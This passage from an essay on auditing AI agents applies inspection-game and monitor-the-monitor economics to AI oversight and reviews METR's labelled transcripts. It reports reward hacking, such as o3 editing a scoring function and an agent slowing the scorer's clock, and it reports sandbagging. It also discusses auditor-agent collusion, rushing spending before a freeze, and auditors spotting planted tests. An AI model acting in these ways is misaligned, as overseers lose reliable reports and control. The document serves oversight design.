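Penalising the auditor for false freezes raises the violation rate, because it makes auditing less attractive. If 5% of audits of honest tasks end in a false freeze and each carries a penalty of 20, the equilibrium violation rate rises to 4.9%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a penalty in a game between an AI "solver" and an AI auditor, where it works in the same direction. A firm has good reason to punish false freezes, but it also needs to raise the reward for catching real violations.

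### Replies to Tsebelis

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected to this result in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Bianco argues that the game should be repeated, and Ordeshook questions whether two players are enough. Repetition matters because police who ease off now may face more speeding later. If they care enough about future speeding, they may keep patrolling even when nobody is speeding.

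Tsebelis argues that the same equilibrium holds even if the players don't know each other's payoffs exactly, or if they switch to whatever has worked better so far. He accepts that a higher penalty can reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust.

He offers little empirical support. He cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. But the evidence would also be unclear if penalties had a modest effect that was hard to measure. Field trials of audit rates are a better test, though they study people rather than AI agents. For auditor agents, his result seems most useful as a warning about what happens when an auditor can cut its own effort.

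### Binding the auditor in advance

In Tsebelis's analysis, if the police patrol at a rate above the equilibrium, drivers stop speeding, the patrols become a waste of money, and the police reduce them. An auditor that cannot reduce its rate avoids this problem. If the firm fixes the audit rate at 13.5%, above the 13.2% threshold, and tells the agents, they can expect to lose by breaking the rules, so in theory they stop. This takes almost no more auditing than the mixed equilibrium, but the auditor has to keep auditing at that rate even when it finds nothing. The penalty now matters again, since doubling *L* lowers the required rate to about 7%.

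Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term "inspector leadership" for an arrangement in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms and finds that the inspected party still complies under reasonable assumptions. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves the case of noisy verification open.

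A summary of a talk by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel, published by the research institute MS2Discovery, adds that deterrence requires the auditor to have inspections left. An auditor with a quota of 1,350 audits a day might use them up by late afternoon, and any agent that knew this could then break the rules safely. The firm can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each task, whether to audit it.

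It is easier to hold software to such a rate than a police force, because a short program can pick tasks at random and send them to the auditor without skipping any to save effort. But people control the program, and a manager who pays for 1,350 audits a day and sees only false alarms will be tempted to lower the rate. A credible commitment might therefore require an outside party to control the rate.

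Fixing the number of audits also doesn't ensure that the auditor reads carefully. If it starts to skim and its detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, the threshold rises to 28%, and a rate of 13.5% no longer deters misconduct.

How an auditor chooses tasks to check can also affect whether agents report truthfully. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines models that report which factors influenced an answer. When the chance of an audit depended on the report, a simulated rational agent left out factors that had influenced its answer. It reported truthfully again when there was a minimum audit rate that applied regardless of what it reported. An auditor that selects tasks based on what agents write about their own work should therefore also select some at random.

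The drawback of commitment is that a bound auditor can't respond to what it learns. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by waiting to see how much people violate the rules. The paper also considers the case where the offender moves first, which Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed because an offender cannot credibly commit to an illegal act.

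AI agents may be an exception. A model's weights normally stay fixed once a firm deploys it, and thousands of tasks may run on the same model, so the firm can measure how often the model breaks the rules and adjust its auditing accordingly. If the violation rate barely responds to audits, the auditor can only stop violations, not deter them, and deterrence no longer justifies a fixed audit rate.

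### Whether AI agents respond to the threat

A freeze on one task doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't carry any lesson from it into the next task. The threat can still influence an agent that was trained with similar penalties, or one whose instructions mention the auditor, if it takes that into account. The firm that operates or sells the agent may also respond to a freeze by choosing a better-behaved model.

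There is fairly good evidence that penalties work in training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes simulated pricing platforms that use Q-learning, a simple method that learns the value of each action from past rewards. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty for charging more than the market average increased. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write code while a second agent audited it. A separate program kept adjusting both agents' rewards because the game has no stable equilibrium. Hallucinations in the code fell by up to 52%. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model thinks about rewards.

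In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequent audits with small fines work better than rare audits with large ones. They trained a small language model to earn high scores from a flawed automated scorer. Random audits replaced the flawed score with a more reliable one and fined the model if the flawed score had been inflated beyond a tolerance. The product of audit rate and fine size was held constant, so standard economic theory predicted equal deterrence.

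Without audits, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training in 66.6% of comparisons. The figure was 67.2% with a 2% audit rate and large fines, and 71.4% with a 20% rate and small fines. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the way training works, since a few enormous fines can dominate an update. More audits also meant more training on the reliable score. A check without fines suggested that this mattered less, but they ran it only at a 5% audit rate, so the extra training may explain more of the result at 20%.

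These experiments changed the models' weights. The evidence is more mixed for deployed agents that only learn of an audit from their instructions. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, real language models responded strongly when told the audit incentives explicitly. When they had to infer the incentives from feedback over repeated rounds, they responded in the same direction but more weakly. So a firm that wants deterrence should probably tell its agents the audit rate and the consequences of a violation.

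Models may also respond in ways the theory doesn't predict. *Oversight is Not Compliance* describes pricing agents under the same regulatory cap. GPT-5.4 mini set its prices just below the cap, while another model treated the cap as a target and overshot it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models acted as merchants who lost reputation when complaints exceeded a tolerance. A model told to lie just enough to stay within the tolerance lied far too much, and its reputation collapsed.

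A liar that calculated perfectly would do better. The tolerance for complaints has to be slightly above the rate of false ones, or honest merchants would lose reputation too, so a merchant can tell some lies without penalty. When the rate of false complaints quadrupled to 20%, the harm that a perfectly calculating liar could cause without penalty rose from 0.023 to 0.125 on the study's scale. False complaints may therefore do more harm as models get better at this calculation than they do with current models, which cheat clumsily.

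Agents can also react to the prospect of losing their budget without behaving any better. The iLands agents that expected to run out of tokens emailed strangers to ask for work. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents risked their own tasks to help a group. The inspection game can't explain this if *g* and *L* cover only an agent's own task. The threat of a freeze also can't prevent accidents, such as the deletion of workloads at Anthropic, because the agent sees no violation to avoid.

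### Telling deterrence from stopping

An experiment that shows an auditor removing offenders may not show that the threat of removal changes anyone's behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents compete in simulated social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, any agent that was reported was immediately removed and earned nothing afterwards, much as if its budget had been permanently frozen.

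Agents fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code often broke the rules even though they faced removal. In marketing and chatbot services, they also filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as violators. Better versions of the system checked the reports and gave less weight to agents that had filed false ones. The best version halved the share of honest agents removed while removing the same share of violators. But Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by which agents it removed. They didn't compare agents' conduct with and without the threat of removal, so their results can't show how much the threat deterred misconduct.

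A firm could test this by telling a random half of its agents about the auditor and comparing violation rates before any freeze takes place. The result would greatly affect how much auditing the firm needs. An audit rate of 13.5% prevents all 100 daily violations if agents respond as the model assumes, but stops about 11 if they don't respond at all. Even an auditor that reads everything would stop only 80 in that case. Until a firm has run this test, it seems safer to choose an audit rate based on the violations it would stop without deterrence.

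### Rushing to beat the freeze

A threat can also bring forward the conduct it is meant to prevent. The best evidence comes from circuit breakers, which halt trading across a stock market after prices fall by a set amount. An investor who fears being unable to sell during a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They find that volatility and trading rise steeply as the market nears the trigger, which makes a halt more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. According to MIT Sloan, they isolated the effect by comparing their model market with and without a circuit breaker. Their data support the model's predictions, though a circuit breaker can either raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

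China's experience fits this account. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the trading halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 did not stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of individual stocks' price ceilings grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. That figure comes from one of several measures and a small group of stocks.

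An agent that expects a freeze might act similarly. If it could see its suspicion score rising, it might prepay for a month of servers, hand money to sub-agents or do the forbidden part of its plan first. These studies concern human investors, so they show only that the incentive exists.

The magnet effect depends on a trigger that traders can anticipate. Random audits don't give an agent that warning, as long as it can't tell which tasks have been selected. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that the effect is weaker when a halt is triggered by volatility instead of a price level. The closest equivalent for agents would be a gate triggered by a sudden burst of spending, because an agent that rushed to spend before a freeze would set it off.

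Hiding the score that triggers a freeze only partly conflicts with deterrence, because a firm can still announce how often it audits and the penalty for a violation. Secrecy also makes it harder for agents to stay just below that score. Wang and colleagues found a first sign of this behaviour when audits targeted responses above a fixed threshold. About 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, although the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

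## Economic theories of monitoring the monitor

The deterrence calculations all assumed that the auditor does its job. An auditor that can recognise 80% of violations might still skim the transcripts, freeze a few tasks at random to look busy, or ignore some agents' violations. A firm could appoint a second auditor to watch the first, but it would then need some way to check that the second was doing its job.

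### The regress argument

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In Plato's *Republic*, written some five centuries earlier, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard at all. The economist Leonid Hurwicz compared the two views in his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*. Juvenal's side of the argument goes as follows:

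1. Anyone who holds power over others may misuse it, and so needs an overseer.
2. An overseer holds power over those it oversees, so it needs an overseer too.
3. The chain has to end somewhere because, in Hurwicz's words, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".
4. The last overseer has nobody above it, so nothing keeps it honest.

In the firm with 10,000 tasks a day, the chain might run from the auditor agent to a second AI system, then to a manager and finally to the owner.

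The weak point is the second half of step 4. An overseer with nobody above it may still lose money if it does the job badly. It may answer to the people below it, or it may be a mechanism that makes no choices. Step 1 is also open to doubt, since some overseers may simply be honest.

Hurwicz also explains why an equilibrium doesn't enforce itself. He separates the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which includes every move the players can make, legal or not. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. The auditor in the inspection game could only choose whether to audit, but in the true game it can also audit without reading, hide what it finds, or freeze a task it has never looked at.

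### Paying the overseer with what is left

Each member of a team bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only a share of what it produces, so everyone has a reason to slack. A monitor can prevent this, but the monitor may slack too. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), a draft of an article that the *American Economic Review* published in 2012, describes this as the problem Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wanted to solve in 1972. They proposed letting the monitor keep whatever remains after paying everyone else, which gives the monitor a reason to watch. If a team earns 100 when everybody works and 90 when somebody slacks, and wages come to 80, the monitor takes home 20 in the first case and 10 in the second.

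Rahman objects that this also gives the monitor a reason to lie. If wages depend on the monitor's report, he can wait until the work is finished, claim that somebody slacked, and keep the wages. The workers could punish him if they expected to deal with him again, but not in a one-off arrangement.

If the firm rewarded an auditor agent with the unspent part of each budget it froze, the auditor would do best by freezing every task at the start. Even freezing an honest task that had already spent $18 of its $50 would earn it $32. A better reward would be the value of finished work minus the cost of violations, because a false freeze would then count against the auditor. But this auditor would have a reason to tolerate violations that profit the firm at other people's expense, such as an agent copying a competitor's customer data. To prevent that, the firm would also have to subtract harm to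 outsiders from the reward, even though it may never have to pay for that harm.

Alchian and Demsetz's idea is more useful for explaining where the chain of monitors can end. The owner already loses money when the auditor is careless, and so has a motive to check it. But the owner has little time, so the check has to be quick.

### Devices, honest guardians, voters and circles

Hurwicz gives several examples of enforcement that works without an endless chain of guards. Some need no human guard at all, such as car park spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. He thinks such devices may be the least important of his examples, but they matter more for AI agents, which act almost entirely through software. A budget cap is one such device, and so is the short program that picks tasks for audit at random. Neither can be bribed, but anyone able to edit the program still could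 be.

He also believes that some people, though perhaps few, are honest enough to enforce rules against their own interest. These "intervenors", as he calls them, need enough power, money or public respect to correct the guardians below them. An auditor model that its developer had successfully trained to be honest would fit the description. The firm would then not have to rely on incentives to keep the auditor honest, but it would need to test whether the training had worked.

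Even without intervenors, voters can end the chain of monitors. If the police and the elected officials who supervise them are both corrupt, citizens can vote the officials out, even though the citizens are themselves under police authority. Staff whose tasks an auditor agent freezes can check it in a similar way. If it freezes too much honest work, they complain, and the firm may replace it. But staff notice a false freeze far more readily than a violation that the auditor let through, so if complaints were the only check, the firm would end up with a lenient auditor.

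Hurwicz's last arrangement is a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard has an overseer. Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if "watching" means successfully making the watched guard truthful, but that assumes most of what the circle needs to achieve. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that each guard in a circle has some indirect control over its own overseer, so the guards can easily collude. If guard 3 catches guard 2 neglecting his duty, guard 3 can stay silent in return for guard 2 going easy on guard 1, who then goes easy on guard 3. Three auditor agents in a circle could also let one another's failures go unreported, without any deal, if they ran on the same model and shared its blind spots.

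### Tirole's model of collusion

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, put collusion between supervisors and the agents they monitor at the centre of a theory of organisations. In his model, a principal hires an agent and a supervisor to find out how productive the agent is. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which it can hide but can't forge. Because the agent profits from the principal's ignorance, it may pay the supervisor to stay silent.

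The agent will pay at most what the report would cost it. In the earlier example, an undetected violation was worth *g* = 10 to an agent and a freeze cost it *L* = 90. Silence is therefore worth 100 to an agent that the auditor has caught. If a share *k* of any bribe actually reaches the auditor, honest reporting must pay the auditor at least

$$r \geq k\,(g+L)$$

With *k* = 1, the firm has to pay 100 for each true report. If half of every bribe is lost in hiding it, the firm has to pay only 50, so it can save money by making secret payments difficult.

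This changes the case for harsh penalties. In the inspection game, doubling *L* to 180 let the auditor check about half as often. In Tirole's model, it also raises the largest possible bribe to 190, so the firm has to raise the auditor's reward too.

Unlike Tirole's supervisor, an auditor agent may be able to act without proof. If the firm pays 100 for every freeze, the auditor profits from freezing honest tasks. It could also threaten an honest agent with a freeze and demand up to 90 for leaving it alone. The firm should therefore reward only freezes that someone else has confirmed from a record that neither the auditor nor the agent can alter. This works well for facts, such as whether an agent rented a server, but less well for judgements, such as whether the task needed one.

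Tirole concludes that coalitions can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and the information passed up the hierarchy. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also consider deals made in advance, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. They find that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. Reading transcripts with a language model may meet that condition, in which case the firm should worry more about an auditor that reads the transcripts and then misreports what it finds.

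### What could bribe an AI auditor

Most AI auditors have no bank account and nothing to buy, so a bribe would have to take a form other than money. If the auditor runs on its own token budget, a supervised agent could send it tokens or do part of its work. This is easy to imagine on a platform like iLands, where agents earn the tokens they run on. Training could also have the effect of a bribe without anyone offering one. If a developer trains the auditor on ratings from the teams whose agents it audits, those teams will rate lenient verdicts highly and the auditor will learn to be lenient.

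An auditor and an agent that run on the same model might also spare each other because they expect their roles to be reversed one day. Neither would normally remember the favour, so the trade would depend on each predicting that the other reasons the same way.

In these cases Tirole's advice still makes sense. The firm can outbid the bribe or block it, and blocking is easier with AI agents than with people. If the auditor reads the agents' transcripts but can't send anything back, they can't negotiate. An agent could still write an offer into its transcript, but the offer would be recorded as evidence against it.

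The analogy fails when the auditor is lenient but gains nothing from it. The auditor may believe a plausible excuse in the transcript, or prefer text that resembles its own. The firm then has no bribe to outbid, and knowing the sum of 100 doesn't help it correct the auditor. Training that rewards correct verdicts might still help by improving the auditor's judgement.

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) extends the economic view by assuming that an AI supervisor is self-interested. The harder the supervisor works, the more accurately it observes what the worker agents produce, and the designer has to reward its effort. In Ray's model, supervision strengthens the workers' incentives but adds a second layer of incentive problems. He also finds that it is efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers. If this holds for real systems, a firm that saves money by having its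 cheapest model audit its most capable agents is making a mistake. But the finding is theoretical, and Ray says his agents are closer to those of reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards, than to language models alone. Kolt is more doubtful that such remedies carry over, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale.

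Tirole's model applies directly to the companies behind the systems. A company that sells both the agents and the auditor loses sales when its auditor freezes its agents too often, and it can make the auditor more lenient without bribing anyone.

### Why longer chains don't help

If an auditor can take a bribe to stay silent, so can the auditor above it. Strulovici studies what happens when each monitor investigates the one before it.

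The reward of 100 that keeps the first auditor from taking bribes also tempts it to accuse agents without investigating. A second auditor therefore has to check its accusations, and the expected penalty for a false one has to be at least 100. If the second auditor exposes 80% of false accusations, the penalty must be 125. But the first auditor would then pay up to 125 for the second auditor's silence, so the second auditor's reward also has to be 125. That reward tempts the second auditor to make unfounded accusations too, so there has to be a penalty of 156 and a third auditor with a reward of 156. At this rate, the tenth auditor needs a reward of 745.

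This simplified version assumes a constant detection rate and no false accusations against honest auditors. Strulovici's proof lets the monitors randomise between investigating, accusing blindly and closing the case, which can slow the growth but never stops it. If there is any upper limit on rewards and investigations sometimes fail, no monitor investigates truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium, so Strulovici's answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one". The failure starts at the far end of the chain. A monitor that expects no honest check on its accusations has no reason to investigate before making them, so the monitor before it faces no honest check either, and so on back to the first.

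The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The monitors have no ethical motives, they value money at a constant rate, and any two neighbours can make a deal. In the basic model, the case also closes as soon as a monitor reports finding nothing. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next monitor investigates either way. The result then requires that the chance of exposing a false accusation and the chance of exposing neglect or a cover-up add up to less than 100%, so it doesn't apply when both are 80%. That doesn't prove that such a chain of monitors would work, but it is a good reason to check the cases an auditor has cleared as well as the ones it has flagged.

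Strulovici sees the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. For auditor agents, the result suggests that adding levels of monitoring is a poor substitute for one level whose honesty the firm can test.

### Secretly requested violations

Rahman proposes such a test. A restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the day's bills. She has no time to check his work. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If the bonus is for finding no mismatch, he will report that the two match, again without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

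In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The same idea works for a monitor who watches a worker. The owner usually asks the worker to work but occasionally, in secret, asks him to shirk. Let *μ* be the probability that the owner asks for work, and let checking cost the monitor 1. The owner pays the monitor 1/*μ* for correctly reporting work, 1/(1 − *μ*) for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If *μ* is 0.99, these payments are about 1.01 and 100. A monitor who checks earns

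$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{0.01} = 2$$

on average. One who never checks and always reports "work" earns 1 and saves the effort worth 1, so he comes out exactly even. Always reporting "shirk" gives the same total. Slightly larger payments make checking the better choice.

Rahman uses this to stop the regress, dividing the monitor's shortcuts into those that change the pattern of its reports and those that don't. The owner can discourage any that change the pattern by choosing suitable tests and payments. A shortcut that never changes the pattern, whatever the workers do, needs no correction because the monitor still detects their violations. For example, an auditor that skipped the second half of every transcript but gave equally accurate verdicts in every situation would do the same job with less work. *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2009), a conference version,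 concludes in its abstract that nobody needs to monitor the monitor. The abstract of the published article, Rahman (2012), more modestly describes the contract as one that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring.

Planting cases is a better answer to step 4 than the circle or the longer chain of overseers, because it doesn't need another overseer of the same kind. The person at the top only has to know the answers to the cases she has planted, not repeat the auditor's work.

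Similar tests are common. Rahman mentions airport security, where the screening agency superimposes images of bombs on the operators' X-ray screens. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the wallets with all the money. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, occasionally includes images whose quality is already known among those that workers rate.

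The contract has several weaknesses, and some are worse with AI agents:

- **Leaks.** The worker can tell the monitor what the owner asked him to do, as Rahman acknowledges. An AI agent can do this without meaning to, because the secret request may be in the transcript that the auditor reads. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker could collude against the monitor.
- **Large payments.** The rarer the test, the larger the reward for passing it. If the owner asks for shirking once in 10,000 tasks, a correct report has to pay 10,000. Training can supply a reward of any size at no cost, but rare and enormous rewards may distort training, as Wang and colleagues suggested about rare and enormous fines.
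- **The cost of the violation.** A worker who shirks on request produces nothing. Rahman suggests requesting something harmless instead, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks. A firm can insert a recorded violation into the auditor's queue, so that no agent has to do anything wrong.

Ann's contract has another problem in a firm where real violations occur. If someone else steals from the till, Bob reports a mismatch on a night when Ann took nothing, and she doesn't pay him. This does no harm in Rahman's theory if the contract keeps everyone else honest. But if the firm plants 100 violations a day among 100 real ones, the contract treats half of the auditor's correct reports as mistakes. Training on those verdicts would teach the auditor to look for signs that a case was planted. The firm should use planted cases to score the auditor and have someone examine all the other cases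 the auditor flags.

### What 59 planted violations can prove

Paying Bob for correct reports makes sense, but an auditor model that is no longer in training gains nothing from passing a test. The firm can still use seeded tests to measure how often the model misses violations and replace it if the rate is too high.

Suppose the auditor misses a share *m* of violations, independently from one case to the next. It passes *n* seeded tests without a miss with probability

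$$(1-m)^n$$

If the auditor's miss rate *m* is 5%, its chance of catching all 59 planted violations is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The chance is even lower if the miss rate is higher. So if the auditor catches all 59, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 tests the chance is 5.1%, which is slightly above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

A stricter standard requires many more tests. Showing a miss rate below 20% takes 14 clean tests, while showing one below 1% takes 299. If the firm wants to allow one miss and still show a rate below 5%, it needs 93. An auditor that misses 20% of violations has practically no chance of passing 59 tests, but one that misses only 2% still has a 70% chance of failing at least one. The firm should therefore fix the number of tests and the pass mark before it starts. If it repeats a failed round until the auditor passes, the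 result no longer supports 95% confidence.

Seeded tests also take much less work than looking for missed violations among real cases. An auditor that detects 80% of violations misses 20 of the firm's 100 each day, and these are mixed in with about 9,900 honest tasks that it also cleared. A random back-check of 500 cleared tasks would include about one of the 20. Back-checks are still useful because they can reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

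The arithmetic holds only if the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose half of all real violations are crude, such as an agent buying gift cards, and half are subtle, such as an agent renting a slightly larger server than its task needs. An auditor that catches all the crude ones and 60% of the subtle ones misses 20% overall. If the firm plants only crude violations, this auditor will pass every test, whether there are 59 or 5,900. Test writers are also likely to plant only the violations they can imagine, which makes the planted cases easier than real ones where the auditor is weakest.

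The auditor must also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones. Real transcripts contain false starts, odd file names and references to earlier work, and an invented one may be suspiciously tidy. If the auditor recognises a planted case, the result shows only how it performs when it detects that it is being checked. A firm can test for this by having a separate copy of the auditor's model sort planted cases from human-confirmed violations. If the copy does better than chance, the planted cases are too easy to recognise.

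The tests don't measure false alarms, so an auditor that froze every task would get a perfect score. The firm could also plant honest tasks, but 59 of them without a false alarm would only show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, which allows up to 495 false freezes a day. Showing a rate below 0.1%, or about 10 false freezes a day, would take 2,995 honest tasks without a false alarm. Having people review a sample of the actual freezes is simpler, since the firm already knows which tasks the auditor froze.

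### The value of a second auditor

A second auditor can examine the same tasks as the first instead of sitting above it. Suppose each misses 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the probability that both miss it is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between one auditor missing a case and the other missing it. With *ρ* = 0.5 this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. With *ρ* = 1 it is 20%, and the second auditor adds nothing.

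More freezes also mean more false ones. If each auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest tasks and either may freeze a task alone, the combined rate for independent auditors is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The firm can instead require both to agree, which cuts false freezes but lets more violations through. For its 100 violations and 9,900 honest tasks a day, the results are as follows:

| Who can freeze a task | Correlation of errors | Violations frozen | Honest tasks frozen |
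|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, working alone | – | 80 | 495 |
| Either of two | 0 | 96 | 965 |
| Either of two | 0.5 | 88 | 730 |
| Two, only if both agree | 0 | 64 | 25 |
| Two, only if both agree | 0.5 | 72 | 260 |
| Any two of three | 0 | 90 | 72 |

If either auditor may freeze a budget, the second one adds about 29 false freezes for every extra violation it catches, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 halves both the extra catches and the extra false freezes, but the firm still pays the full price of a second auditor. If both auditors must agree, the same correlation raises false freezes from 25 to 260 a day, because the auditors more often wrongly flag the same honest tasks.

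Three independent auditors deciding by majority would freeze 90 violations, compared with 80 for a single auditor, and only 72 honest tasks instead of 495. But this improvement depends heavily on the auditors' errors being independent, and measurements of existing models give reasons to doubt that they are. A firm can measure the correlation between the errors of two of its own auditors by giving them the same planted cases. If each misses 20% of 200 cases, they should have about 8 misses in common if their errors are independent, and about 24 if the correlation is 0.5.

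Even a low correlation in this test may not last. Agents trying to avoid a freeze will look for tricks that work on both auditors, and every trick that succeeds raises the correlation for the violations that matter most. The auditors should therefore differ in more than their instructions. One might be a language model that reads the transcript, and the other a program that compares the network logs with what the agent was supposed to do.

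### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Very capable agents may do work that people can't judge directly. One proposal is a chain in which people check a modestly capable AI system, that system checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on up to the strongest agent. Every link in the chain has to work, whereas auditors who examine the same task side by side can catch what others miss. If each of three links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 73% of the time.

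The chain may still be better than a direct check, because each checker is closer in ability to the agent it checks. If people could judge the strongest agent correctly only 40% of the time, a three-link chain would be more accurate as long as each link succeeded more than 74% of the time. Adding links helps only if the smaller gaps in ability make each link reliable enough to offset the extra chance of failure. It doesn't help if the systems in the middle collude.

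A firm can test the whole chain by planting a violation at the far end and checking whether a warning reaches a person. It doesn't need to understand how each link works, and the earlier arithmetic of the 59 tests still applies. But the planted violation has to be as subtle as one the strongest agent would devise, and people who can't judge that agent's work may not be able to invent a violation that subtle.

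## How well AI auditors detect misconduct in tests

In many of the examples so far, the auditor had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best AI auditors achieve similar rates on transcripts of real agents, at least for some kinds of misconduct. Measuring these rates requires transcripts whose correct verdict is already known, which are hard to obtain.

### METR's labelled transcripts

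METR (2025) had begun using AI monitors to check for cheating in its evaluations, but it didn't know how reliable the monitors were. In October 2025 it published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models work on software and research problems. The two main kinds of misconduct in MALT are reward hacking (cheating on a scored task, for example by altering the scoring program) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

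The reward hacking in MALT happened without prompting. METR searched its existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and people then reviewed each case. This produced 103 transcripts, more than 40 of them from OpenAI's o3. In one, an agent had to make a training program run faster while still training the model. It skipped the training and submitted the original model as its result.

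METR found no severe sandbagging in its ordinary runs, so most of the examples are artificial. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext or imitate a weaker model, and collected 1,505 transcripts. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, so METR used another model to remove those mentions.

People confirmed that 1,014 transcripts contained no misconduct. METR presumes that another 8,229 are honest but estimates that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. Labels with that error rate are too inaccurate for measuring a false-alarm rate of 5%, so METR scored its auditors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

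The auditor reads each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages included each time as context about the task. It returns a score from 0 (definitely no misconduct) to 10 (definitely misconduct) and a reason. The tester chooses the score at which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more honest work, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. METR compared detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because its staff could review roughly that many flagged runs during an evaluation.

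At that rate, METR's best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking figure comes from only about 100 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. METR also reports the probability that an auditor scores a random dishonest transcript higher than a random honest one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. This was 96% for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor can sound nearly perfect by this measure and still miss one case in eight at the threshold the tester uses.

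### What the auditors caught and missed

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught o3 cheating on a task to build a system for solving a programming problem. In that task, o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program and edited the scoring function so that every answer passed. It also described the plan in its reasoning.

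Much stronger models were clearly better at detecting reward hacking but barely better at detecting sandbagging. Some of the improvement may not be real, because METR put 7,179 of the transcripts online in 2025 and the newer auditors may have seen some of them in training. The lack of progress on sandbagging is probably due more to limited evidence than to the auditors' judgement. An agent that cheats leaves the cheating in its code, and METR's auditors caught about as much reward hacking when the agents' written reasoning was hidden, though few of those transcripts included any reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the auditors worse at catching sandbagging. An agent that deliberately gives a poor answer can look exactly like one that couldn't find a better answer, and METR expects that some sandbagging is impossible to detect from a single transcript.

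Even the 80% is probably optimistic, because METR's agents were following instructions to sandbag and often did so obviously. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably tell those models from benign ones.

Auditors also miss misconduct that a person would notice at once. METR describes an agent that was told to make a program run faster and instead slowed the scorer's clock, so that the program appeared 1,000 times faster. The change took a few lines of code, with a comment explaining its purpose. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A manager who read only that explanation would have been wrongly reassured. METR blames its simple prompts for some of these failures, and o4-mini was one of the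 weaker auditors. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that the 20 violations its auditor misses each day are subtle or minor.

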